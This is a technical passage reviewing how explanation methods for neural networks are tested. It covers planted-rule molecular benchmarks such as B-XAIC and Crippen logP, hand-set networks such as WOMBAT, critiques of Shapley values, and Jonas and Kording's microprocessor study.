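No model could have matched both references. In one molecule, IQA gives two carbon–nitrogen pairs energies of −13.8 and −19.4 eV, although even the strongest carbon–nitrogen bonds take less than 10 eV to break. IQA balances these large attractions with large positive atomic energies, such as 16.9 eV for one of the carbons. The model in the earlier study had only pair energies, so it could not do this. The later model could, because it also had atomic energies, but the total energies could not determine how to divide the energy between atoms and pairs.

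Shimamura and Nomura then trained the model on the IQA atomic energies too. The error in the atomic energies fell to about 0.2 eV, and the forces stayed almost as accurate as before. The model's pair energies also moved closer to the IQA values, with a correlation of 0.93, although the model was not trained on IQA pair energies. The model's pair energies were still wrong by about 2 eV on average, and many pairs that repel each other in IQA attracted each other in the model.

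This experiment is also relevant to the explanation offered for the noble gases. IQA uses the same atomic boundaries as QTAIM, so if a division of this kind helped a network to transfer, training on it should improve predictions for unfamiliar molecules. Shimamura and Nomura tested this with molecules of 20 to 23 atoms, larger than any in training. The model with IQA labels predicted their total energies and forces about as well as an ordinary Allegro model trained on the same structures. Organic molecules are very different from liquid argon, but the result suggests that the narrow networks may have transferred well because they had less freedom to overfit, whether or not their atomic energies resembled those of QTAIM.

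## Benchmarks whose labels follow a known rule

Atomic energies have several definitions, and a researcher has to choose one before scoring an explanation. Inventing the property avoids this problem. If a researcher labels a molecule "active" exactly when it contains a carbonyl group, the atoms that make it active are known. The labels are artificial, but the molecules, the network and the explainer can all be real.

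When researchers label a benchmark using a known rule, they know what determines each label. They can also use the rule to test whether an explanation is true of the model, but only if the model has learned the same rule.

### Scoring a ranking of atoms

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a rule that a computer can check, such as "contains a carbonyl group".
2. Take real molecules from a database and label each one by the rule.
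3. Train a network on the labels until it classifies new molecules almost perfectly.
4. Run the explainer on the network's predictions, which gives every atom a score.
5. Compare the scores with the atoms named in the rule.

The usual measure for the last step is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easiest to understand as a count of pairs, each made up of one atom from the rule and one other atom:

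$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the rule atom scores higher}+\tfrac12\times\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Butanone, for example, has five atoms besides hydrogen, two of which form the carbonyl group. Suppose an explainer gives the oxygen a score of 0.9, the carbonyl carbon 0.5, the next carbon along the chain 0.6, and the two end carbons 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each carbonyl atom with each of the other three carbons gives six pairs. The oxygen scores higher in all three of its pairs and the carbonyl carbon in two of its three, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

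The measure needs no cut-off between important and unimportant atoms. But it depends only on the order of the atoms' scores, so lowering the oxygen's score from 0.9 to 0.61 would not change it. It is also undefined for a molecule without a carbonyl group, which has no pairs to count.

### From measured labels to planted ones

Many researchers have tested explainers on MUTAG, a set of about 200 molecules with measured labels for whether they cause mutations. They treated nitro groups as the right answer because these groups often cause mutations. However, *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) points out that measured labels may also depend on subtler factors, so nobody can be certain that the nitro group explains a particular molecule's label.

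McCloskey, Taly and colleagues removed this uncertainty in *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019) by inventing the binding rules. For example, a molecule might "bind" only if it contained both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. They balanced each dataset to include equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second and neither. Without this balance, almost every molecule with a fluoride might also have a carbonyl, and a network could ignore the carbonyl and still usually be right.

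Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, reused these data to compare explainers across four kinds of graph neural network. They tried 195 configurations for each combination and kept the most accurate tenth of the networks, all of which predicted with more than 95% accuracy. Integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) did best overall. CAM works on networks whose last step averages a list of numbers *hᵢ* over the atoms and multiplies the result by a list of weights *w*:

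$$\text{prediction}=\frac1N\sum_i w\cdot h_i$$

The score of atom *i* is *w·hᵢ*. These scores account for the whole prediction, but *hᵢ* contains information from neighbouring atoms, so a high score doesn't always mean the atom itself matters.

Attention scores did poorly, though the group tried only one way of turning attention into attributions. Networks with random weights, used as a control, gave attributions no better than chance. For trained networks, attributions became less accurate late in training, even without overfitting. Prediction accuracy alone therefore doesn't show when a network's attributions will be most accurate.

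Simple rules can make an explainer look better than it is. In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021) ran CAM on two of these tasks with the same kind of network. CAM scored 0.99 when the rule was "contains a benzene ring", but 0.62 when the rule required an amine, an ether and a benzene ring together. Random scores got 0.61 on the first task and 0.50 on the second. The 0.61 is probably above 0.5 because a molecule with two benzene rings has several acceptable answers, and the benchmark counts whichever fits best.

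### Rules that produce a number

Most chemical predictions are numbers, not classes. A convenient rule for these is the Crippen model of logP, which measures how much a compound prefers octanol, an oily alcohol, to water. The model sorts atoms into about 100 types according to their element and the atoms bonded to them, then adds up a fixed contribution for each:

$$\log P=\sum_i n_i\,a_i$$

Here *nᵢ* is the number of atoms of type *i* and *aᵢ* is the contribution of one such atom. The contributions come from a fit to measured values, so they only approximate the real ones. But if a computer generates the labels with this formula, we know each atom's exact contribution to the label.

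Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used the Crippen contributions as the correct answers for one of their tasks, and most explainers matched them poorly. Henderson and colleagues think these answers were wrong because the networks had learned measured solubility, which is related to logP but more complicated. If they are right, even a perfect explainer could have matched the Crippen contributions poorly. The original paper is ambiguous about what the networks were trained to predict, because it describes the task as predicting Crippen logP but takes the molecules from a solubility dataset.

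They suggested training on Crippen logP itself, and Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023), in *Do machines dream of atoms?*, did so. Their main model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It received each molecule as a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which small fragments are present. To score an atom, the explainer removed every fragment containing it and measured how much the prediction changed. The group compared the atom scores *s* with the Crippen contributions *g* by their overlap:

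$$\text{overlap}=\frac{s\cdot g}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

An overlap of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means that every sign is reversed. The average overlap was 0.54 for the forest and 0.47 for a graph neural network explained by removing atoms from the molecule one at a time. Giving every atom an equal share of the predicted logP scored 0.32, even though equal shares don't distinguish between atoms.

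Part of the shortfall came from the explainer's use of fragments. In one molecule, removing a carbonyl carbon from the fingerprint also removed the ring it belonged to and parts of the attached groups. Rasmussen and colleagues made a second key, which gives each atom the summed contributions of everything that disappears with it. The overlap for this molecule rose from 0.66 to 0.99, and the average rose from 0.54 to 0.75. However, the overlap for the equal-share explanation also rose, from 0.32 to 0.61, so the explainer's lead shrank.

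Even the overlap of 0.99 was partly accidental, because the two heat maps looked alike although the forest had not learned the rule. The forest assigned almost no contribution to each fragment of the ring, whereas in the Crippen model most of the fragments make sizeable contributions that nearly cancel.

The opposite happened with a molecule containing a furan ring (four carbons and an oxygen). The forest predicted its logP to within 0.01, but the overlap between the heat map and the second key was −0.33. Rasmussen and colleagues found that the forest had learned a non-additive rule. Adding the furan fragment to two others raised the predicted logP by 0.36, but adding it to the full molecule lowered the prediction by 0.35. The heat map correctly showed how the forest treated the ring, but it scored poorly on the benchmark because the Crippen formula has no such interaction.

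### Smooth fields and edge detectors

The same additive design works for continuous fields. A researcher can define the label as a sum of known functions, one for each grid point:

$$y=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Point *i* then contributes exactly *fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ′)* relative to a baseline *x′*. Mamalakis and colleagues built a synthetic geoscience benchmark on this principle.

In a real field, neighbouring points usually have similar values, which makes explanations harder to score. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, studied this effect with artificial 64-by-64-pixel images. Each image contained one or two four-block patterns, shaped like a T or an L. The background was random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. In the simplest problem, the network had to tell a T in one corner from an L in another. In harder ones, the patterns moved and rotated, or the class depended on whether the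 T and the L were both bright, both dark or one of each.

The group ran 16 attribution methods on images that the networks classified correctly. For comparison, they also used four "explanations" that ignored the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. No method was consistently best, and many did not do significantly better than these alternatives. With smoothed backgrounds, one edge detector beat nearly all the attribution methods on both the moving patterns and the bright-or-dark problem. The moving patterns had to be very conspicuous for the networks to reach the required 80% accuracy, and this probably helped the edge detector.

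Smoothing the background usually made the attributions match the patterns less well. Clark and colleagues blame suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no relation to the label but help a network to remove noise. Suppose that one pixel contains a signal plus background, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the background:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n,\qquad x_1-x_2=s$$

If the label depends only on the signal *s*, *x₂* alone carries no information about it. But a network that computes *x₁ − x₂* recovers *s* exactly, so it relies equally on both pixels.

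Clark and colleagues consider an input important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so they count any importance given to *x₂* as a false positive. But the model does use *x₂*, so an attribution that gives it importance describes the model correctly. The same conflict could arise in climate science if a network subtracted the temperature of a nearby region to remove a shared fluctuation. Low scores on this benchmark therefore show that it is risky to read attributions as maps of where the signal is, but not necessarily that the attributions misdescribe the network.

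### Seven tasks on real molecules

B-XAIC, by Proszewska and colleagues, contains 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL and seven yes-or-no tasks. It is larger than its predecessors and also tests explainers on molecules that contain nothing for them to find. PAINS in the table are patterns that often cause false alarms in drug screening, and the benchmark uses a published list of 480. An indole is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen. The last column gives F1 scores that weight yes and no answers equally for GIN, the most accurate graph neural network tested.

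| Does the molecule contain... | Molecules that do | Atoms in the pattern, on average | F1 of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a boron atom? | 2% | 4% | 99.5% |
| a phosphorus atom? | 13% | 4% | 99.9% |
| a halogen atom? | 56% | 6% | 99.9% |
| an indole? | 37% | 31% | 98.2% |
| a PAINS pattern? | 33% | 34% | 91.9% |
| more than four rings? | 30% | 64% | 99.5% |
| a ring of more than six atoms? | 6% | 27% | 70.0% |

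The benchmark uses the AUROC for molecules that contain the relevant pattern. In molecules without it, no atom should stand out, so an explainer passes if none of its scores is an outlier. A score is an outlier if it lies outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times that half's width. This test works for explainers with very different scales, because multiplying all the scores by a constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change which are outliers.

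The results for atoms, averaged over the seven tasks, differ between families of explainer:

| Family | How it works | Pattern present (AUROC) | Pattern absent (share passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, such as integrated gradients | measures how the output responds to each input | 0.81–0.87 | 0.39–0.79 |
| Graph-specific, such as GNNExplainer | looks for influential atoms, subgraphs or messages | 0.66–0.77 | 0.64–0.98 |
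| Perturbation-based (sampled Shapley values) | removes atoms in many combinations | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Surrogate | explains a simpler network trained to imitate the first | 0.60–0.69 | 0.12–0.22 |

Gradient-based methods are best at finding a pattern that exists, but they often highlight atoms when there is none. Integrated gradients scored 0.85 on molecules with a pattern, but passed the test for only 39% of molecules without one. Two graph-specific methods, PGMExplainer and SubgraphX, passed for 98% and 94% of molecules without a pattern, but ranked the atoms of real patterns less well (0.76 and 0.74). Results were worse for bonds, where no explainer scored above 0.72 on patterns, and the one that reached 0.72 passed for only 2% of molecules without a pattern.

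A pass on an empty molecule is weak evidence by itself. Suppose an explainer gives every atom a random score spread evenly between 0 and 1. The middle half of the scores runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, so an outlier would have to lie below −0.5 or above 1.5, which is impossible. This useless explainer would pass nearly every time, and only its AUROC of about 0.5 would reveal the problem. Proszewska and colleagues therefore treat the test as a minimum requirement. The pass rates also depend on how far beyond the middle half a score must lie to count as an outlier. When that distance is 3 times the width of the middle half instead of 1.5 times, integrated gradients pass on 70% of molecules, although the explainers rank in a fairly similar order.

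A method's failure can be ambiguous too. Saliency, one of the gradient-based methods, measures how sensitive the output is to each atom. A network that correctly predicts that a molecule contains no boron can still be more sensitive to some atoms than others. Saliency would then highlight those atoms, which reflects the network's sensitivity accurately even though none of them is boron.

The scores also vary with the network. Deconvolution, another gradient-based method, passed on 79% of the molecules without a pattern when explaining GIN but on only 26% with GAT, a less accurate network that uses attention. Scores can also vary between studies of the same kind of network. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) trained their own GIN networks on B-XAIC in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*. For large rings, integrated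 gradients scored 0.34 in their study and 0.67 in the 2026 revision of B-XAIC. Their score for deconvolution on halogens was 0.07, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. The two groups may have treated negative scores differently, or their networks may have differed. A ranking of explainers from a single study is therefore not a reliable guide for choosing one.

### Small changes with large effects

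Explaining a property cliff, where a small change in a molecule greatly changes a property, is usually more useful to a medicinal chemist than finding a boron atom. Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, built a benchmark from pairs of similar molecules that show such cliffs. In each pair for the heart protein hERG, the molecules' measured potency in blocking the protein had to differ by more than a factor of 100. The correct explanation was the part of the structure that differed. The benchmark also includes pairs for an enzyme family that breaks down drugs, with each molecule labelled active or inactive.

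Most explainers did badly, with F1 scores from 0.10 to 0.29, although that was at least ten times better than random. However, the networks also predicted the properties poorly. Their typical error on hERG was 1.2 to 1.4 log units, or a factor of about 20, and their AUROC on the enzymes was 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. If a network's predictions don't reflect the effect of a small change, a faithful explainer shouldn't highlight that change. The experiment therefore shows that this combination of networks and explainers is not ready to explain cliffs, but it doesn't show which of the two caused the low scores.

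The answer key is also less certain than a planted rule, because the labels are measurements. Selecting the largest differences in potency will also select some of the largest measurement errors.

Another dataset in the same study shows that a high score can be just as hard to interpret. It contains 587 compounds in three classes of liver toxicity, and its key is a list of 12 fragments that chemists associate with liver damage. The networks predicted the correct class 38% to 43% of the time, while always choosing the largest class would be correct about 39% of the time. Yet the attributions matched the fragments with an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.94. The networks had learned so little about toxicity that they can hardly have relied on the right fragments to predict it, so the high attribution scores must have some other cause.

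### Accurate networks that don't follow the rule

A network can predict every held-out label correctly without using the rule that generated the labels. McCloskey and colleagues found that networks with perfect accuracy on held-out molecules had still learned spurious correlations from their datasets. They confirmed this by using the correlations to construct molecules that the networks labelled incorrectly. For these networks, an explainer that highlighted exactly the fragments that determine the label would have scored better than one that revealed the spurious correlations, even though it would have been less faithful to the network.

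Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, make this a general objection to many benchmarks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of the problems they raise. One is that a network may never look for a planted pattern. Suppose that every molecule contains either pattern A or pattern B, and the network has to say which. It could compute

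$$\text{output}=1-2b$$

where *b* is 1 if B is present and 0 otherwise, and answer "A" when the output is positive. This network is always right, but it doesn't use pattern A at all. An explainer that highlights A because the answer was "A" matches the key and misdescribes the network.

A network may also need only part of a pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports this for a popular artificial benchmark in which the pattern is a small "house" of five connected points, where smaller pieces of the house already lead to the correct prediction. The effect on the score can be large. Imagine that a network recognises indoles by three of their nine ring atoms, and that a perfectly faithful explainer gives those three a high score and every other atom zero. The three atoms win all their pairs and the other six tie, so the AUROC is

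$$\frac{3\times1+6\times\tfrac12}{9}=0.67$$

That is a mediocre result for a flawless explanation. Clark and colleagues recognise the same problem in their images, so one of their measures counts only the share of total importance that falls inside the pattern and does not require all of the pattern to be highlighted.

Faber and colleagues also warn that a trivial explanation, such as highlighting a point's nearest neighbours, can match an answer key without reflecting anything the network does, as the edge detector did. They still recommend artificial datasets designed to avoid these problems, and built three.

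Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues instead trained networks on deliberately misleading data and changed the answer key to match. They labelled molecules by whether they contained a group P, but made a second group, Q, appear alongside P more and more often in the training data. As the overlap grew, the networks became better at picking out molecules with both groups, although they had not been trained to do so. A faithful explainer should then highlight Q as well as P. CAM and integrated gradients generally did this best. The test still assumes that a network that picks out these molecules uses all the atoms of both groups, but an explainer at least scores higher for exposing the network's mistake.

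Proszewska and colleagues tested whether their networks relied on the atoms of each pattern by changing those atoms to carbon. The F1 score fell from almost 100% to below 1% for boron, phosphorus and halogens, from 99% to 9% for indoles, and from 94% to 40% for PAINS. This is strong evidence that the networks rely on the single atoms. The evidence for indoles is weaker because eight of the nine ring atoms are already carbon, so the swap shows that the network depends on the nitrogen but not that it uses the whole ring system. For PAINS, the network still recognised many of the molecules, either by something outside the listed pattern or by what remained of its shape.

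The networks also recognised boron, phosphorus, halogens and indoles almost perfectly in random combinations of atoms that could not exist as molecules, so they probably did not rely on what usually surrounds these patterns. The group did not run the carbon test on the ring tasks. The network for large rings is also a doubtful choice for testing explainers. Its F1 score is 93% when the classes are weighted by frequency, but only 6% of molecules have a large ring, and a network that always predicted "no" would score about 92%.

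In the revised version of B-XAIC, Proszewska and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for some small molecules by deleting atoms in every possible combination and running the network on each result. Because the values were exact, an explainer's approximation error could not account for any mismatch with the labels. The values ranked the right atoms almost perfectly on the simplest tasks but much less well on PAINS and large rings. For some PAINS molecules the AUROC was as low as 0.10, which means the atoms in the pattern ranked close to last.

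Exact Shapley values can still mislead, because the network may respond strangely to a molecule with half its atoms missing, which is unlike its training data. Whatever the cause, a low score on PAINS can't confidently be blamed on an explainer. The group also scored only the molecules that the network classified correctly, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a network can classify a molecule correctly for the wrong reason.

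Proszewska and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee that a network relies only on the intended pattern. They defend B-XAIC as a unit test, a small check that a software component must pass before anyone tries it in a larger system. If an explainer can't recover a simple rule that the network demonstrably uses, they argue, it is too early to try it on a complex property. This argument is convincing for boron, phosphorus and halogens, where there is good evidence about what the network uses, but less convincing for PAINS and large rings, where the network has not been shown to use the rule.

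Passing a unit test is also weak evidence that a method will work on harder problems. Rasmussen and colleagues note that methods that fail on simple patterns can probably be discounted, but that it is unclear whether those that succeed will also work for more complex properties. A network trained on a cleaner dataset is more likely to follow the planted rule, but we can be certain that it does only if people set its weights themselves, as in WOMBAT.

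## Networks whose workings are known by construction

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on pictures whose correct answers depended on objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. The researchers therefore set the weights themselves instead of training networks. When a person chooses every weight, we know the rule before running any explainer, and a strange attribution cannot come from a shortcut learned in training.

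Their main hand-set network finds the most common colour among the patches in an image. It detects a colour by adding three signals, one each for the right amount of red, green and blue, and subtracting 2, so the result is positive only when all three are present. Later layers count the matching pixels. Integrated gradients failed the group's test on this network with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey.

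### Logic gates for molecules

*WOMBAT*, by Matuszek and colleagues, applies the same idea to chemistry. It consists of 14 graph neural networks with hand-set weights. Each detects one motif, such as a carbon with two hydrogens and a chlorine, in real molecules. Atom *i* sends its neighbour *j* the message

$$m_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^{\mathsf T}W_{from})\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^{\mathsf T}W_{to})\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^{\mathsf T}W_e)$$

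Here *x_i* and *x_j* describe the two atoms, *e_ij* describes the bond, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so the message works as a logical AND and is nonzero only if the sender, the receiver and the bond are all of the right kind. Each atom then adds up its messages and a fixed bias. A bias of −2, for example, keeps an atom at zero until three messages arrive, which lets the network count neighbours.

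After the last layer, the network has to decide whether any atom has all the required features. Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of this step, called the readout:

$$r_1=\max_i\,p_i,\qquad r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_i)\Big),\qquad p_i=\prod_j\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{i,j})$$

The product *p_i* is another AND, positive only if atom *i* has every feature. Both readouts then apply a logical OR across the atoms. The first takes the largest *p_i*. The second multiplies the terms 1 − *p_i*, which gives 0 if at least one atom has every feature and 1 otherwise, then subtracts the result from 1.

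The network for aldehydes needs only one layer and two features. Feature A means "carbon with one hydrogen, double-bonded to oxygen", and feature B means "carbon with one hydrogen, single-bonded to another atom". In acetaldehyde (CH₃CHO), the carbon next to the oxygen gets a 1 for A from the oxygen and a 1 for B from the methyl group, so the output is 1. In acetone, the corresponding carbon has no hydrogen, so both features and the output are 0. Larger motifs take more layers, up to seven, because information travels one bond per layer.

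The group tested the networks on molecules from the public database PubChem. For each motif, they used up to 5 million molecules that contain it, 5 million that don't, and 5 million near misses that share at least half of its fragments. The networks made no errors, but for some motifs nearly all the test molecules lacked the motif. The rarest motif occurs in only 24 of the molecules, and two others occur in 34 and 248. Nobody has formally proved that the networks are correct, but anyone can read the rule from the weights, which is impossible for most trained networks.

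The rules are also looser than the published motif definitions, because this kind of network can count an atom's neighbours more easily than it can distinguish them. For one motif, the two definitions differ on whether the motif is present or which atoms belong to it in 184 of 248 molecules. This doesn't undermine the test, because the answer key follows the looser rule and the aim is to check whether explanations are true of the model.

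### Seven explainers, two readouts

Matuszek and colleagues scored seven explainers by how well they ranked motif atoms above other atoms. The AUROC values are averages over the 14 motifs, and the last column gives the number of motifs for which an explainer ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested.

| Explainer | How it scores atoms | AUROC with *r₁* | AUROC with *r₂* | Perfect motifs with *r₂* |
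|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | adds up slopes between a blank input and the molecule | 0.971 | 0.999 | 11 |
| Shapley value sampling | adds inputs in random orders | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 |
| SubgraphX | searches for an important connected fragment | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Saliency | takes the slope at the molecule itself | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Input × gradient | multiplies that slope by the input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0 |
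| GNNExplainer | fits a mask that preserves the prediction | 0.534 | 0.536 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | trains a small network to score bonds | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored exactly 0.500 on 13 of the 14 motifs, which is what an explainer gets for giving all atoms the same score. Their averages are higher only because both did well on aldehydes. Explanations that gave all atoms the same score also passed the benchmark's other test, taken from B-XAIC, in which no atom should stand out when the motif is absent.

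PGExplainer fails because it scores a bond using the final activations of the two atoms it joins. In these networks, most atoms, including many in the motif, end up with activations of zero because the layers pass the evidence to one or a few atoms. PGExplainer can't distinguish a motif bond between two such atoms from an irrelevant one. The cause of GNNExplainer's failure is less clear. The group tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule, and none gave a correct explanation.

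GNNExplainer did better than chance on the trained networks of B-XAIC, so it isn't useless. It may do badly on the hand-set networks because they switch abruptly between "no" and "yes", while it searches by small adjustments. Matuszek and colleagues tested one less abrupt design, with minimums in place of products, but it didn't help.

The network's effect is even clearer for saliency. Both readouts classify every tested molecule correctly, but switching to *r₂* cut saliency's score from 0.972 to 0.500. With *r₂*, the output is already at its maximum of 1 when the motif is present. A tiny change in the input leaves it there, so every slope is zero. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it also uses slopes at weaker versions of the molecule, where the output is still rising.

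With *r₁*, the slopes don't vanish, but the maximum depends on only one atom at a time. If a molecule contains two copies of the motif, saliency can highlight one and miss the other. This counts as an error because the answer key includes every copy. One could object that either copy is enough for the prediction, so removing one would change nothing. Even when we know all the weights, and therefore how the network reaches its answer, we still have to decide how to divide the credit between two sufficient causes.

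### Identical predictions, different attributions

Integrated gradients did best with the second readout, but they can still give credit to an atom that makes no difference. A function with two inputs shows how:

$$f(s,t)=\min\big(1,\;s(1+t)\big)$$

Let *s* be 1 if the motif is present and *t* be 1 if a certain neighbouring atom is present. If the motif is absent, *f* is 0 for both values of *t*. If it is present, *f* is 1 when *t* = 0 and still 1 when *t* = 1, because the minimum reduces 2 to 1. So *t* never changes the output for real molecules.

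Integrated gradients move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in a straight line, so at step *α* both inputs equal *α*, and *f* = *α* + *α*² until this reaches 1. That happens at *α*\* = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, after which *f* is flat. Up to that point the slope with respect to *t* is *α* and the slope with respect to *s* is 1 + *α*, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\int_0^{0.618}\alpha\,d\alpha\approx0.19,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_s=\int_0^{0.618}(1+\alpha)\,d\alpha\approx0.81$$

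The two scores add up to 1, as they should, but the neighbour gets 19% of the credit for a prediction it can't affect. The Shapley value of *t* is 0 with the same baseline, because adding *t* leaves the output at 1 if *s* has already joined and at 0 if it hasn't.

Although the simpler function *g(s,t)* = *s* gives the same output as *f* for every real molecule, integrated gradients give *t* a score of zero for *g* but not for *f*. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the method gives the same scores to any two networks that agree on all inputs, including fractions. This result does not apply here because *f* and *g* differ on inputs such as half a motif with half a neighbour, which no real molecule has.

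Matuszek and colleagues built a pair of real networks that behave this way. On the first, the one-layer aldehyde network, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules. The second has six layers and an extra feature that means "bonded to something", which is true of every atom in an ordinary molecule. Several layers multiply the motif signal by the sum of this feature over the neighbours, much as *f* multiplies *s* by 1 + *t*. With the second readout, the two networks give identical predictions on real molecules. The average AUROC on the six-layer network was still 0.97, but only 7.6% of the explanations were perfect, because the method also gave credit to atoms outside the motif.

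PGExplainer is just as sensitive to such rewriting. Its share of perfect explanations rose to 100% on a two-layer version of the aldehyde network and fell to 5% on a three-layer version.

The leak also occurs in a network that nobody designed to cause it. One of the 14 motifs includes a nitrogen atom with particular carbon chains attached, and the network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. At step *α* of the path, the signal in the four-carbon circuit is

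$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3)$$

because each message multiplies three quantities that have all shrunk to *α*. The signal is zero until *α* is about 0.91, then climbs steeply. In one molecule, the fourth carbon belonged to a methyl group outside the motif. The network recognises the motif with or without it, but near the end of the path the methyl group helps to switch the circuit on, so it got more credit than some of the motif's own atoms. Oddly, the prediction drops to 0 if one fades out only the methyl group and stops partway. Integrated gradients gave imperfect rankings for about 15% of the molecules with this motif.

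Exact Shapley values can be misleading as a reference. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists functions of up to four yes-or-no inputs for which these values are nonzero for irrelevant inputs or zero for relevant ones, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that such problems are rather frequent. An input counts as relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output.

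Suppose the output is "*x₁* or *x₂*", with *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 0. The first input alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. If missing inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is ¾ when we know neither input and ½ when we know only that *x₂* = 0. Once we know *x₁*, the expected output is 1 whether or not we know *x₂*. The Shapley value of *x₂* is therefore ½(½ − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = −⅛. It is negative because learning that *x₂* is 0 lowers the expected output when *x₁* is unknown, but it is misleading if we want to know what made the output certain.

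### Additive explainers on additive models

Ranking atoms correctly is less demanding than giving the right amounts. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested the amounts with models that are sums of separate parts:

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Each part *f_j* uses only a few of the inputs, *D_j*, so its contribution can be computed directly, even if its weights were set by training. The explainers also represent a prediction as a sum, usually with one term per input, so they should suit these models particularly well. If a part combines inputs 1 and 2, the correct answer doesn't determine how to divide its contribution between them, so the test compares the whole contribution with the sum of the explainer's scores for both inputs.

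Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers on 2,000 artificial formulas, and all five became less accurate as the formulas had more inputs and interactions. They also trained additive models on house prices, criminal records, credit applications and small images of digits. They measured error by the angle between the correct and reported contributions, with 0 for the same direction and 1 for a right angle. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, had errors of at most 0.003 on the first three datasets and 0.049 on the images. LIME, which fits a linear model around each input, had errors from 0.06 to 0.95.

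A variant called SHAPR did worse than SHAP, which surprised the researchers. SHAPR accounts for correlations between inputs, as the observational Shapley values of Chen and colleagues do, so it is at a disadvantage in a test of how accurately an explanation describes the model.

The study also tested a common shortcut for judging explainers, which is to treat the sum of an explainer's scores as a prediction and trust the explainer if that prediction is accurate. For some of the models, explainers with accurate sums tended to have accurate individual scores, but for others the relationship was weak, with rank correlations as low as 0.2. Errors in individual scores can cancel in the total, as they do for atomic energies.

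### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

An explainer could get every score right and still give no account of how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) looked for such an account in a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and a close relative of the one in the Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started three video games and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

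"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped only one or two games. Transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, which some games need while starting up and others don't, so it would be wrong to conclude that one of the 385 is specific to Donkey Kong.

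Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five transistors shown as examples was directly involved in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip holds the results of its arithmetic, but for one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

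The analysis closest to a sparse autoencoder expressed the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns. Some of the patterns matched real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but these matches revealed little about how the chip processes instructions.

Jonas and Kording point out that their experiments were partly to blame. Starting a game uses many functions at once, and disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also had no numerical score for understanding, so they relied on their own judgement, though few engineers would dispute their verdict. Finding a feature in a flow emulator that follows vorticity is much like finding the chip's clock signal. The match can be real without explaining how the emulator makes its predictions.

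### How far the results carry over

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank explainers. They built it to study individual failures, and say it shows that a failure can happen but not how often it does in trained networks. Zhang and colleagues make the same point in logical terms. If an explainer is claimed to work on every network of a certain type, one failure refutes the claim, but no number of passed tests can prove it.

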